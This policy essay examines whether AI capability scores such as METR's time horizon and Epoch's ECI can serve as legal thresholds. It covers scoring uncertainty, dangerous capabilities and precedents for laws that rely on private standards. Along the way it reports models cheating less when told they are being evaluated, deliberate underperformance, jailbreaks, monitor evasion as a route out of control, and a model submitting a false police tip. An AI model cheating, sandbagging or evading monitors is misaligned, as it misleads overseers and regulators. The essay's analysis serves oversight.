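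In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

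The result matters for time horizons because METR counts cheating as failure and, according to its summary on Sol, the wording of prompts and instructions can influence how much a model cheats. Adding one sentence to a prompt might therefore change one model's horizon but not another's. Using the same prompt for every model would make a test reproducible but not necessarily fair.

This evidence concerns conduct such as cheating more than hidden ability. To hide its ability, a model would have to recognise a capability test and have a reason to fail it. METR's *Notes* describe an investigation of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests in which recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. The reason to fail could come from the developer's training, much as Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised an emissions test.

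A regulator could look for deliberate underperformance in the records of a model's attempts, but a time-horizon evaluation produces more than a thousand attempts. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes a METR investigation with about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help analyse them. AI reviewers also make mistakes. In a study covered by OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, they detected 71% to 81% of cases of underperformance, all created for the study by the researchers. They also raised about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so a flag from an AI reviewer would be enough to investigate a developer but not to penalise one.

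### Whether a composite is harder to move

A composite index is partly protected against inflated scores. Cheating or special training on one benchmark has little effect on an index built from more than 50, and independent testers produce some of the scores. A time horizon is more exposed because a handful of long tasks can determine it.

The strength of the reply depends on how many results a model has. Suppose a model scores 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, and its developer lowers that score to 30%. On that benchmark alone, the model looks 8.5 ECI points weaker. If it has 50 results that count equally, its overall score falls by only about 0.2 points. But Epoch AI requires just four results between 10% and 90%. With only four results, the same change would lower the overall score by about 2.1 points, which is nearly two months of progress at the frontier. A developer with 50 results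 would have to lower about a dozen of them by as much to get the same effect.

New models often have few test results, and their developers supply many of the early ones. The index is therefore easiest to move just after release, when a regulator would most want to use it. A law could require a minimum number of results from independent testers before a model is covered, but a developer could then delay its duties by limiting testers' access to the model. Treating the model as covered until those results arrive would remove the benefit of delaying.

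Even 50 results offer little protection against a change that could lower all of them, such as a lower reasoning setting, a smaller budget or a general tendency to underperform. Epoch's formula would fit the lower scores well, because they would look like those of a less capable model. Uneven underperformance would be easier to notice because some scores would be lower than expected from the others, but an honest developer that had concentrated on coding might produce a similar pattern. Epoch uses the best result on each benchmark, which helps guard against lowered scores, provided that somebody outside the company has tested the model at full effort.

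### Two errors near the line

Whatever the settings, a law with a numerical threshold will sometimes cover models it should exempt and sometimes miss models it should cover. Both errors are most likely for models that score near the threshold. Legislators can't eliminate these errors, but they can decide which error to risk more by specifying whether the estimate, the lower end of its range or the upper end has to reach the threshold.

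The figures below come from METR's data as Metavert reproduced them in October 2026, with an invented threshold of eight hours.

| Model | 50% horizon (95% range), hours | Lower end above 8? | Estimate above 8? | Upper end above 8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 (2.7–10.4) | no | no | yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 (3.1–12.8) | no | no | yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 (3.3–13.6) | no | no | yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 (3.9–11.6) | no | no | yes |
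| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 (5.3–60.6) | no | yes | yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 (8.5–55.1) | yes | yes | yes |

With the same threshold and the same test results, the law would cover one model, two or all six. If the lower end must cross the threshold, the law is unlikely to cover a model whose true horizon is under eight hours, but it would probably exempt some whose true horizon is over. Requiring only the upper end to cross has the opposite effect.

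The choice also changes when the law begins to apply. Suppose the threshold is 24 hours and the range runs from half to twice the estimate. The law would cover a model once its estimate reached 48 hours under a lower-end rule, or 12 hours under an upper-end rule. Each is one doubling away from the threshold, or about four months at a doubling time of 131 days. On the ECI, with a threshold of 160 and a range of three points either side, the corresponding estimates are 163 and 157, each about two and a half months from the threshold.

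Legislators could instead start from the harm that each error does. Let p be the probability that a model is really above the threshold, M the harm from missing such a model, and W the harm from wrongly covering one that is below it. Covering the model does less expected harm when

p × M > (1 − p) × W

If missing a model is four times as bad as wrongly covering one, the law should cover any model with more than a 20% chance of being above the threshold. A rule that requires the lower end of a 95% range to cross the threshold raises that chance to 97.5%, which makes sense only if wrongly covering a model is 39 times as bad as missing one. A rule that requires only the upper end to cross makes sense if missing a model is 39 times as bad as wrongly covering one. Few laws would call for either extreme, so it would usually be better to state the rule as a probability than to tie it to an end of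 the range.

The probability is only as reliable as the range used to calculate it, and METR's ranges don't account for errors in the human times or for the choice of scoring rule. Sol's range under the usual rule ends at 40 hours, but leaving out the cheating attempts gives an estimate of 71 hours. A law therefore has to specify the scoring rule for the probability to mean much.

A lower-end rule would also reward a developer for providing fewer results and shorter access, which widen the range and push its lower end down. An upper-end rule would give the developer a reason to provide more access, since a narrower range might bring the upper end below the legal threshold. But the test must be hard enough to produce an upper end. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, it couldn't put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. Under an upper-end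 rule, even unlimited access for METR could not have brought the model below the threshold until someone wrote harder tasks.

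## How well a general score tracks particular dangers

A law that settles all these scoring rules could still cover the wrong models if a general score is a poor guide to danger. Legislators worry about specific harms: a criminal might use a model to break into a hospital's network or make a pathogen more dangerous, a model might escape its developer's control, or AI might speed up AI research until nobody can supervise it. Neither the time horizon nor the ECI measures these dangers directly, so each is useful only if the models with high scores are also the ones that could cause them.

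### Why dangerous abilities rise with general ones

Harmful tasks mostly require ordinary skills. Breaking into a computer involves reading unfamiliar code, guessing where it is weak, writing a program to test the guess and trying again after each failure, which is much like repairing a bug. Planning a biological attack requires understanding scientific papers. A developer that makes its model better at programming and science therefore unintentionally makes it more useful to criminals too.

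Test results fit this account. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes rapid improvement in every domain tested. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. AISI calculated that METR's software time horizons doubled every 4.2 months over roughly the same period.

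The evidence for biology is similar. The four-capability version of the ECI from September 2026 included WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. WMDP's biology and chemistry questions drew mainly on the same capability as the ordinary science questions in GPQA and the maths problems in FrontierMath, so a model that is good at the harmless questions will usually be good at the hazardous ones too.

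Most of this evidence is about trends over time, but a legislature needs to compare models. The most useful figure would be the correlation between general scores and scores on a test of each danger, across many models of about the same age. AISI compared the pace of two trends and did not correlate individual models' scores. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) listed two tests of dangerous capability, CVE-Bench (attacking known software flaws) and ProtocolQA (questions about laboratory procedures), but only as possible future experiments.

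Even if a general score were highly correlated with a dangerous capability, it could be a poor measure of how far that capability had advanced. Suppose models start with a time horizon of one hour for both software and some dangerous task, and the software horizon doubles every four months while the dangerous one doubles every eight. After two years, the software horizon is 64 hours and the dangerous one is eight. On a logarithmic scale the two are perfectly correlated, but a legislator who treated them as equal would be wrong by a factor of eight. These doubling times are plausible, since AISI estimated eight months for cyber tasks in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026.

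### Time horizons in different fields

METR's study of other fields used nine existing benchmarks. For each one, METR estimated how long people would need to answer the questions and fitted the same kind of S-shaped curve that it uses for software. In mid-2025, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in science questions, contest maths and programming. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when a model had to operate a computer through its screen or a web browser. A model with a 100-minute horizon in software would therefore have had a horizon of about 1 to 2.5 minutes on these tasks.

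The horizon for computer use was growing at about the same rate, but METR judged it to be roughly two years behind. It may also have been short simply because models clicked the mouse inaccurately. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the two benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to this problem. Fixing it could sharply lengthen the computer-use horizon while hardly changing the model's general score.

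METR describes each of these estimates as noisy. For some benchmarks it had only a model's overall percentage, so it had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. It stopped using hours for questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of half an hour to an hour. Success fell so slowly with length that the model's horizon would have been more than 1,000 minutes. A video's length is a poor measure of how hard the question is. Time may also be a poor measure of difficulty for some dangerous tasks. An expert might need a day to answer a question about a toxin, or one minute after finding the right paper.

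Cyberattacks are much closer to METR's software tasks. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives a 50% horizon of 3.1 to 3.2 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, about a quarter of the 12 hours METR estimated for Opus 4.6.

| Field | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science, maths and programming, best models of 2025 | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
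| Operating a computer, best models of 2025 | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | measured by another method | about 20 months |
| METR's software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 4.3 months |
| Cyberattack tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | about 3 hours | 5.7 months |

### Cyberattack

A factor of four is two doublings, or less than a year of progress. Part of that factor may also come from the testing budget. When researchers reran the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed and let it use 10 million tokens, its cyber horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Some of that gain could come from having another try, though attackers can also retry.

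General scores track cyber ability less closely at the frontier. Two models from spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did far better than the trend on AISI's cyber tasks. On METR's tasks, an early version of Mythos Preview had a horizon only about 45% longer than Claude Opus 4.6's, which is roughly half a doubling. Both tests were near their limits by then, so neither figure is precise. Even so, regulators relying on a threshold in METR's hours would have seen only a modest increase when the British government's testers at AISI were seeing a much larger one in cyber ability.

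AISI also runs "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model has to take over. One, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps. GPT-5.5 completed it in three attempts out of ten, and a later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six out of ten. That version was also the first model to complete the second range, in three attempts out of ten. The version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested earlier did worse, so a score can be out of date even when the model's name hasn't changed.

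The ranges are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to the network. AISI doesn't know how well these results would carry over to real systems whose owners are watching for intruders. A general score is even less direct evidence about those systems, since a regulator would first have to infer the result on the range from the score.

### Biological misuse

The best model scored 88% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 61% for human experts, and 81% on its chemistry questions, compared with 43% for experts. The group behind the four-capability index attributes such results mainly to broad recall across a field, which is different from doing science. A person who wants to cause an outbreak still has to obtain materials, grow an organism and notice when an experiment has gone wrong.

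The ECI tracks this danger more closely than the time horizon does, because it includes science benchmarks. However, once models surpass experts in knowledge, another ten points on the ECI may mean little additional information for an attacker. The remaining obstacles are practical, and few benchmarks test them.

Regulators would do better to ask how much a model adds to what someone could do without it, which no general index measures. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) advises them to separate "minimal" from "substantial" increases in risk by comparing each model with a suitable base case. For biology, a tester could give one group of novices the model and another group only an internet connection, then compare how far each gets with a harmless laboratory task.

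Suppose a university trains a small model on genetic sequences that is very good at predicting which mutations help a virus evade immunity, but can't write software or answer a maths question. Its time horizon would be close to zero, and it would have too few usable benchmark scores to get an ECI, so it would be exempt under any threshold in hours or points, however low.

A capable general model can now run a specialised one, explain the results and suggest the next step. It is therefore no longer safe to assume, as it was when general models were weak, that a specialised model is dangerous only in the hands of an expert who can interpret its output. Raman and colleagues warn about smaller, specialised tools being combined with the abilities that general models already have. A general score would cover the general model's part of this danger but miss the specialised tool's, and nobody would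 have scored the two together.

### Loss of control

To escape its developer's control, a model would need both the ability to do so and some tendency to act against instructions. The time horizon is relevant to the ability, because a model that can finish a week of an engineer's work could copy itself to another computer or disable a monitoring program more easily than one that loses track of its task after ten minutes.

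But the same model can have very different time horizons under different conditions, and whether it can reason in writing matters a great deal for control. In a 2026 study, frontier models had a time horizon of about three minutes when they had to answer without written reasoning. Developers monitor models partly by reading that reasoning, so a model that needs it to do hours of work could not easily work out a long plan without leaving a record. A model that could do hours of work without written reasoning would be considerably more worrying, even if its ordinary time horizon and ECI were the same.

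A general capability score does not measure a model's tendency to misbehave. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, Fortune, 2026). This was one of several cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites during Anthropic's evaluations and internal use. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

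No plausible capability threshold would have caught this, because filling in a web form takes a person only a few minutes. Haiku just needed an internet connection and had to make something up. A stronger model might have had better judgement and left the form alone, or it might have written a tip that detectives believed, and we couldn't have predicted which from its score. Capability affects how much damage bad conduct can do, so it makes sense to examine the conduct of strong models more closely, but that doesn't mean weak models behave well.

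### Automation of AI research

METR's time horizon should track the automation of AI research better than it tracks other dangers, since its tasks come from software and machine learning and include the research problems in RE-Bench. It measures an important part of the work. But research also involves deciding which problem is worth solving and whether a result means anything, and a program can't easily score those decisions.

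METR added tasks of this kind in November 2026. In one, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The same models were completing software tasks that take a person days.

Models' judgement has improved, but the improvement is hard to plot. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The bar was presumably low if nobody found the designs useful. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on such tasks will remain difficult to establish, and a rating like "borderline above the bar" would be hard to use as a legal threshold.

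OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap by converting models' ECI scores into METR time horizons and comparing these with the horizons OpenAI and Google report for internal work. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the best models of September 2026, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for its real work.

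These ratios are probably too large. Naam's conversion extends a relationship well beyond the tasks it has been tested on, and it uses the 80% horizon, the less reliable of METR's two figures. Employees also make some impossible requests, and if these were more than a fifth of the total, every model's 80% horizon would be zero. Still, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or roughly 22 months at one doubling every 131 days. Even if the true gap is a fraction of that, a law that treated METR's hours as hours of real research would apply much too early.

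METR also examined a company directly, at Anthropic in October 2026. The results suggest that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. This kind of assessment measures the danger more directly than any benchmark, but it is difficult to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of it.

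### Safeguards, access and scale

A filter that blocks questions about pathogens makes a model safer without changing its score. AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safety rules on nearly any subject. Computer Weekly reports that the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. Every system they tested could still be bypassed, and protection varied widely between systems. Two models with an ECI of 160 could therefore give a criminal very different amounts of help.

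Access to a model can change suddenly. Once a company publishes the model's parameters, anyone can run it and remove the safeguards, and the company can't withdraw it. AISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from June 2026 that was the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks at the time of testing. It was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 at short cyber tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 at longer ones. This put it four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models.

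The frontier has recently risen by 14 points a year on the ECI, so a lag of four to seven months is about five to eight points. A law that covered only models within five points of the leader could easily leave out GLM-5.2. If someone used GLM-5.2 to hack a network, the existence of a stronger model would do little to reduce the harm to the network's owner.

Attackers do use such models. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned on 24 November of "a marked rise" in attacks since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but the centre didn't consider them novel, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

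For common crimes, the price of an attempt and the number of people making one may matter more than how difficult a task a model can manage. Suppose a criminal can afford to attack 20 companies with an expensive model that succeeds half the time, or 1,000 companies with a cheap one that succeeds 5% of the time. The expensive model yields 10 victims and the cheap one 50. A time horizon or an ECI score describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, but doesn't include the price of an attempt or the number of attackers.

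A threshold low enough to cover every cheap model that criminals use would also subject hundreds of harmless products to the law. When access is resold, the model may already be above the threshold, and the failure lies in how the company checks its customers. Both cases need rules on security and access, which adjusting the score cannot replace.

### A filter for more specific tests

Of the dangers discussed here, the time horizon best tracks the automation of AI research, at least for work that a program can check, and it tracks cyberattack nearly as well. The ECI best tracks the scientific knowledge involved in biological misuse. For models with enough results, Epoch's separate cybersecurity index should be a better guide to attacks than its general one. Neither organisation's measure tracks conduct closely.

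A general score tracks particular dangers well enough to filter which models need testing. Suppose that 10 of 100 new models could seriously help with a cyberattack, and that a general threshold covers 30 models, including nine of those ten. If the law required strict safeguards for every model above the threshold, 21 developers would have to lock down models that pose no such danger. If the threshold only determined who must take a cyber test, those 21 would lose some time and money but would not have to apply the safeguards. Regulators already use training compute in this way. Raman and colleagues describe it as the common initial metric for finding models that need closer oversight, and a capability score could serve the same purpose.

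Tests of particular dangers also stop separating the best models, often sooner than general tests do. AISI's set of short cyber tasks has only six that take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Such a test can still be more useful than the general score to a regulator deciding on safeguards, who needs to know whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing rather than how the best models rank. Passing every task shows that the model can do it. A test that is too easy becomes misleading only if passing it no longer indicates a serious danger.

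The filter's misses are harder to correct, because a missed model never takes the specific test that could reveal the danger. In the example, one dangerous model in ten goes untested. The filter would always miss the specialised biology model, since no threshold on general capability is low enough to include it. A law that uses a general score therefore needs a second trigger for testing, such as a duty to test any model trained on data about dangerous pathogens, whatever its general score.

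## What it means for a law to rely on one organisation's method

A regulator who uses a general score to decide which models need testing needs someone to produce that score. METR and Epoch developed their measures as research, and neither organisation has a duty to keep producing them. If a statute referred to either measure, choices that the organisation's staff now make for scientific reasons would determine which companies have legal duties.

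### Who makes the decisions

METR controls nearly every step in measuring a time horizon. Its staff choose the tasks, hire the experts who supply the human times, run the models and decide whether a suspicious run counts as cheating. METR also decides which models to measure, giving priority to evaluations that help to assess the risks of autonomous AI but sometimes testing a model to answer a research question or "just out of curiosity". It publishes an estimate only when it is willing to stand behind the figure. This policy is sensible for researchers with limited time, but under a statute a company might escape regulation because METR had no time to test its model, and a company that disagreed with a ruling on cheating could appeal only to METR.

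Epoch AI decides which benchmarks count, how many results a model needs to be scored and which two models define the scale. It has less control over the raw scores, many of which come from developers and other testers. Epoch has full rights over the index, so it could change the formula or stop publishing without asking Google DeepMind, which paid for the original research, or any government that relies on the score.

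### Money, staff and access

METR gets most of its funding from foundations and individual donors. It has taken no money from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by their employees or at their direction. But the companies give it extensive free access to their models, which METR relies on for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A company that disliked its model's score could withdraw that access.

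Epoch depends heavily on one donor. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists gifts of $70,000 or more. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving gave about $48 million of the roughly $50 million in gifts with stated amounts, and nearly half of that $48 million arrived in October 2026. Epoch also does contract work for companies whose models it ranks, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Its work for OpenAI included developing FrontierMath, one of the benchmarks in the ECI.

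Epoch invests some of its funds in a diversified portfolio that includes semiconductor and AI stocks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) suggests a stricter standard, under which evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Nothing suggests that Epoch's investments or clients have influenced the ECI, and Epoch looks for full editorial independence in the projects it accepts. But if a change to the index could bring a listed company under regulation, decisions by Epoch's staff might affect the value of shares Epoch holds. A legislature would probably want Epoch to sell those shares before relying on the index.

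METR's staff page lists 25 technical and seven operations employees, in addition to its leadership and policy staff. METR needs people who could otherwise work at an AI company, and elizabethbarnes writes in *Quick takes* that it has to compete directly with those companies to hire them. Epoch tests frontier models first, so smaller models tend to have fewer results.

The two organisations are also less independent of each other than a regulator seeking a second opinion might like. Epoch worked on a software engineering benchmark for METR in 2025, and Jean-Stanislas Denain, one of two lead authors on the paper behind the ECI, is now on METR's technical staff. The European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules, pays both organisations for technical advice.

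METR has had unusual access to models that the public can't use. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Epoch has also had some early access, and tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release.

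Companies provide all this access voluntarily and attach conditions to it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR expects different terms in future. METR also restricts such information internally, using the six levels of secrecy in *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026). METR might therefore know that an unreleased model had passed a legal threshold and be unable to tell the regulator. A law that relied on METR's measurements would have to override these conditions or require developers to report the result themselves.

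### What an outsider can reproduce

Anyone can repeat METR's calculation, because METR publishes its analysis code and the raw results. Nguyen and Fithian, and also ErnestScribbler, used such data to find problems with the published horizons. Repeating the measurement is much harder, because about 85% of the tasks are private to keep them out of models' training data. METR will also run an open-weight model only through a provider that stores none of the data. A government laboratory could use Hawk, METR's open-source platform for running evaluations, as at least one government unit already does. But it would still need the private tasks from METR, and people who would judge suspicious runs the way METR does.

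Epoch's code and most of its data are also public, so a developer could recompute its own score or see how the score would change without a particular benchmark. Recomputing the score would confirm Epoch's arithmetic but not the underlying benchmark results, which are harder to check because some benchmarks keep their questions private and some scores come from the developers.

### Anthropic's version of the index

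Anthropic copied Epoch's implementation of its formula and applied it to a combination of Epoch's data and Anthropic's internal test results. It introduced the resulting index, the Anthropic ECI or AECI, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a technical report released with the model in April 2026. The first version covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Anthropic warns that AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

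The two indices can still produce similar scores. Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 in Epoch's September data and 160.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. The difference equals about three weeks of progress at the frontier, but a law with a threshold of 161 would cover the model under Epoch's index but not Anthropic's.

The most obvious reason two such indices might disagree is their choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Anthropic's models generally do better on software benchmarks than their general ECI would predict, and worse on maths. Suppose a model performs at a level of 165 in software and 157 in maths. An index that weights the two subjects equally gives it 161, while one that gives software three-quarters of the weight gives it 163. Anthropic calls the selection of benchmarks its greatest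 uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It uses the benchmarks its staff regularly track, and acknowledges that this is also a form of selection.

A less visible problem is that few models and benchmarks appear in both Anthropic's results and everyone else's, so Anthropic has little evidence of how hard its private benchmarks are compared with the public ones. If the shared results made the private benchmarks look two points harder than they are, Claude models would score up to two points too high. Other companies' models aren't tested on those benchmarks, so their scores would hardly change. This error matters little when Anthropic compares its own models with one another, but it would be serious if a law used the scores to compare Anthropic with its competitors.

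The indices also treat a model's settings differently. If a model scores 60% in maths and 40% in coding at one setting, and the reverse at another, Epoch would credit it with 60% on both because it uses the best result on each benchmark. Anthropic treats each setting as a separate model and follows the one with the highest overall score, so it would credit the model with 60% on only one of them. The size of a point may also differ. Anthropic's chart fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, as Epoch does, but the caption doesn't mention Epoch's second anchor, GPT-5.

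Estimates of the pace of progress also depend on the data. When METR used the AECI to examine Anthropic's progress, it estimated that scores had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, but only 1.4 times when it included other developers' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) relays METR's two explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

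Nobody outside Anthropic can settle such questions by recalculating the AECI, because most of the benchmarks are private. At first even the scores were hard to obtain. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses scores read off a chart, although later system cards print figures for the newest models. Anthropic recalculates the whole index as it adds data, so a new score for an old model doesn't exactly match the one published before.

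If a statute required "an ECI score above 160", or a score from "an equivalent method", each developer could honestly calculate its own score and get a different answer. The law would have to specify the data, the formula and whose calculation counts.

### Fixed editions and moving ones

A legislature can adopt a private standard in two ways. Static incorporation by reference names a fixed edition, such as the ECI calculated from a listed set of benchmarks with data from a specified date. Dynamic incorporation by reference adopts whatever the organisation publishes in future.

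A fixed edition causes little constitutional trouble, because legislators have seen what they are adopting and the private body can't change it afterwards. American federal agencies generally have to use a fixed edition when they incorporate a publication into their regulations, because the Federal Register's rules limit the incorporation to the approved edition. The drawback is that AI tests become outdated quickly. The best models outgrew Time Horizon 1.1 within four months.

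A dynamic reference stays current as the tests change, but it lets the organisation change the law. A change to the test tasks, like the one that lengthened GPT-5's measured horizon, could bring a company under regulation without any vote or public decision.

American courts have a doctrine against handing public power to private bodies in this way. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with a majority of miners, set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised scheme in which boards of producers proposed minimum prices, because a public commission had the power to approve or change them.

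The court applied the same idea in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). American telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, among others. A private nonprofit estimates how much the fund will need each quarter, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimate to set the rate companies pay. If the FCC does nothing for 14 days, the figures count as approved. The challengers argued that the FCC was rubber-stamping a private body's decision. The court disagreed by six votes to three, because the FCC appoints the nonprofit's board, approves its budget and can revise its estimates, and the nonprofit may not make policy.

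None of that is true of METR or Epoch. No government appoints their directors or approves their budgets, and no official can correct a time horizon. A federal law that automatically covered every model above METR's latest 24-hour estimate would be much easier to challenge than the telephone fund was. If an agency had to review METR's estimate and issue the decision itself, the arrangement would look far more like the one the court upheld. The 14-day rule suggests the review needn't be elaborate, provided the agency has real authority to refuse.

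Drug regulation is a possible precedent for dynamic references. Since 1938, federal law has treated a drug as adulterated if it falls short of the standards in the *United States Pharmacopeia*, which a private nonprofit revises continually. But Congress let the government override the book's tests. If the government considers a test inadequate, it can ask the nonprofit for a better one and write its own if none arrives. Chemists also agreed far more on how to test a medicine than AI researchers do on how to measure general ability.

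In state law, the California Supreme Court accepted a moving reference in *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), which concerned a proposal to tie firefighters' pay in Alhambra to average pay in Los Angeles. The court thought Alhambra had some protection because Los Angeles had its own reasons not to overpay its firefighters. METR likewise has a reason to be accurate, since its reputation depends on it. But Los Angeles was a public employer and paid for its own mistakes, while METR would bear little of the burden if it wrongly brought a company under SB 53.

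European law reaches a similar result through *Meroni v High Authority*, which the Court of Justice decided in 1958. The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had delegated the running of a scheme that subsidised scrap metal by charging steel companies. The two bodies that ran it were set up under Belgian private law. An Italian steelmaker challenged its bill and won. The court allowed an authority to delegate clearly defined executive tasks under its supervision, but not wide discretion over policy. Applying a fixed formula to a fixed list of benchmarks might count as such a task. Delegating the choice of next year's benchmarks would be harder to defend, because that choice helps determine who is covered.

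The EU uses some private methods of measurement. It caps the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide in cigarette smoke, and manufacturers measure them with methods from ISO, a private standards organisation. Dutch health groups objected that the readings are too low because ISO's smoking machine leaves open the tiny ventilation holes in a filter, which smokers partly cover with their fingers and lips. But in 2022 the Court of Justice upheld the reference to ISO's methods. The legislation lets the Commission adapt the measurement as science develops, so a public body can respond if the private method proves poor. Article 51 of the AI Act gives the Commission a comparable power over benchmarks for general-purpose models, which it could use to adopt a particular edition of a capability index and replace it later.

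### Credit ratings, LIBOR and consumer prices

American regulators relied on private credit ratings for decades. From 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission let brokers hold less capital against bonds that recognised agencies rated highly. The companies that issued the bonds chose and paid the agency, so a strict agency risked losing business to a more generous one. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave their top rating to huge numbers of securities built from risky mortgages. The government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities given Moody's top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

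The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission was still removing them in 2023. Banks now have to judge for themselves whether a borrower is likely to pay, which takes more work and gives less uniform results than looking up a letter grade.

METR avoids the worst feature of the ratings business because the companies it measures don't pay it. But the rules also guaranteed demand for ratings whether or not the ratings were good, and a law that required METR's number would have the same effect. Developers and regulators would have to keep using the number even after someone invented a better measure, and changing the law might take years.

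LIBOR was an interest rate used in loans and financial contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each working day, a group of banks estimated what it would cost them to borrow from other banks. The British Bankers' Association discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest. Traders at several banks asked colleagues to submit higher or lower figures to profit on their own trades. During the financial crisis, some banks also understated their borrowing costs to look healthier. The scandal became public in 2012, when British and American authorities fined Barclays about £290 million.

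Banks could manipulate LIBOR partly because there were few real loans to check their estimates against. METR's long tasks have a similar weakness, because most of their human completion times are estimates. METR doesn't profit from a high or low time horizon as traders did from LIBOR, but a law could give someone a financial interest in the result, such as a developer who supplies the results or an evaluator who owns AI shares.

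Getting rid of LIBOR took years. Britain's regulator announced in 2017 that it would stop pressing banks to submit estimates after 2021, and the last group of banks setting dollar LIBOR continued until mid-2023. Many contracts had no workable instructions for what to do when the rate disappeared, so Congress passed a law in 2022 that replaced it in those contracts with a rate based on one the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates from actual overnight loans. The New York Fed's rate is usually lower than LIBOR was, so the law adds a fixed amount, 0.26161 percentage points for three-month LIBOR, to avoid shifting money from lenders to borrowers.

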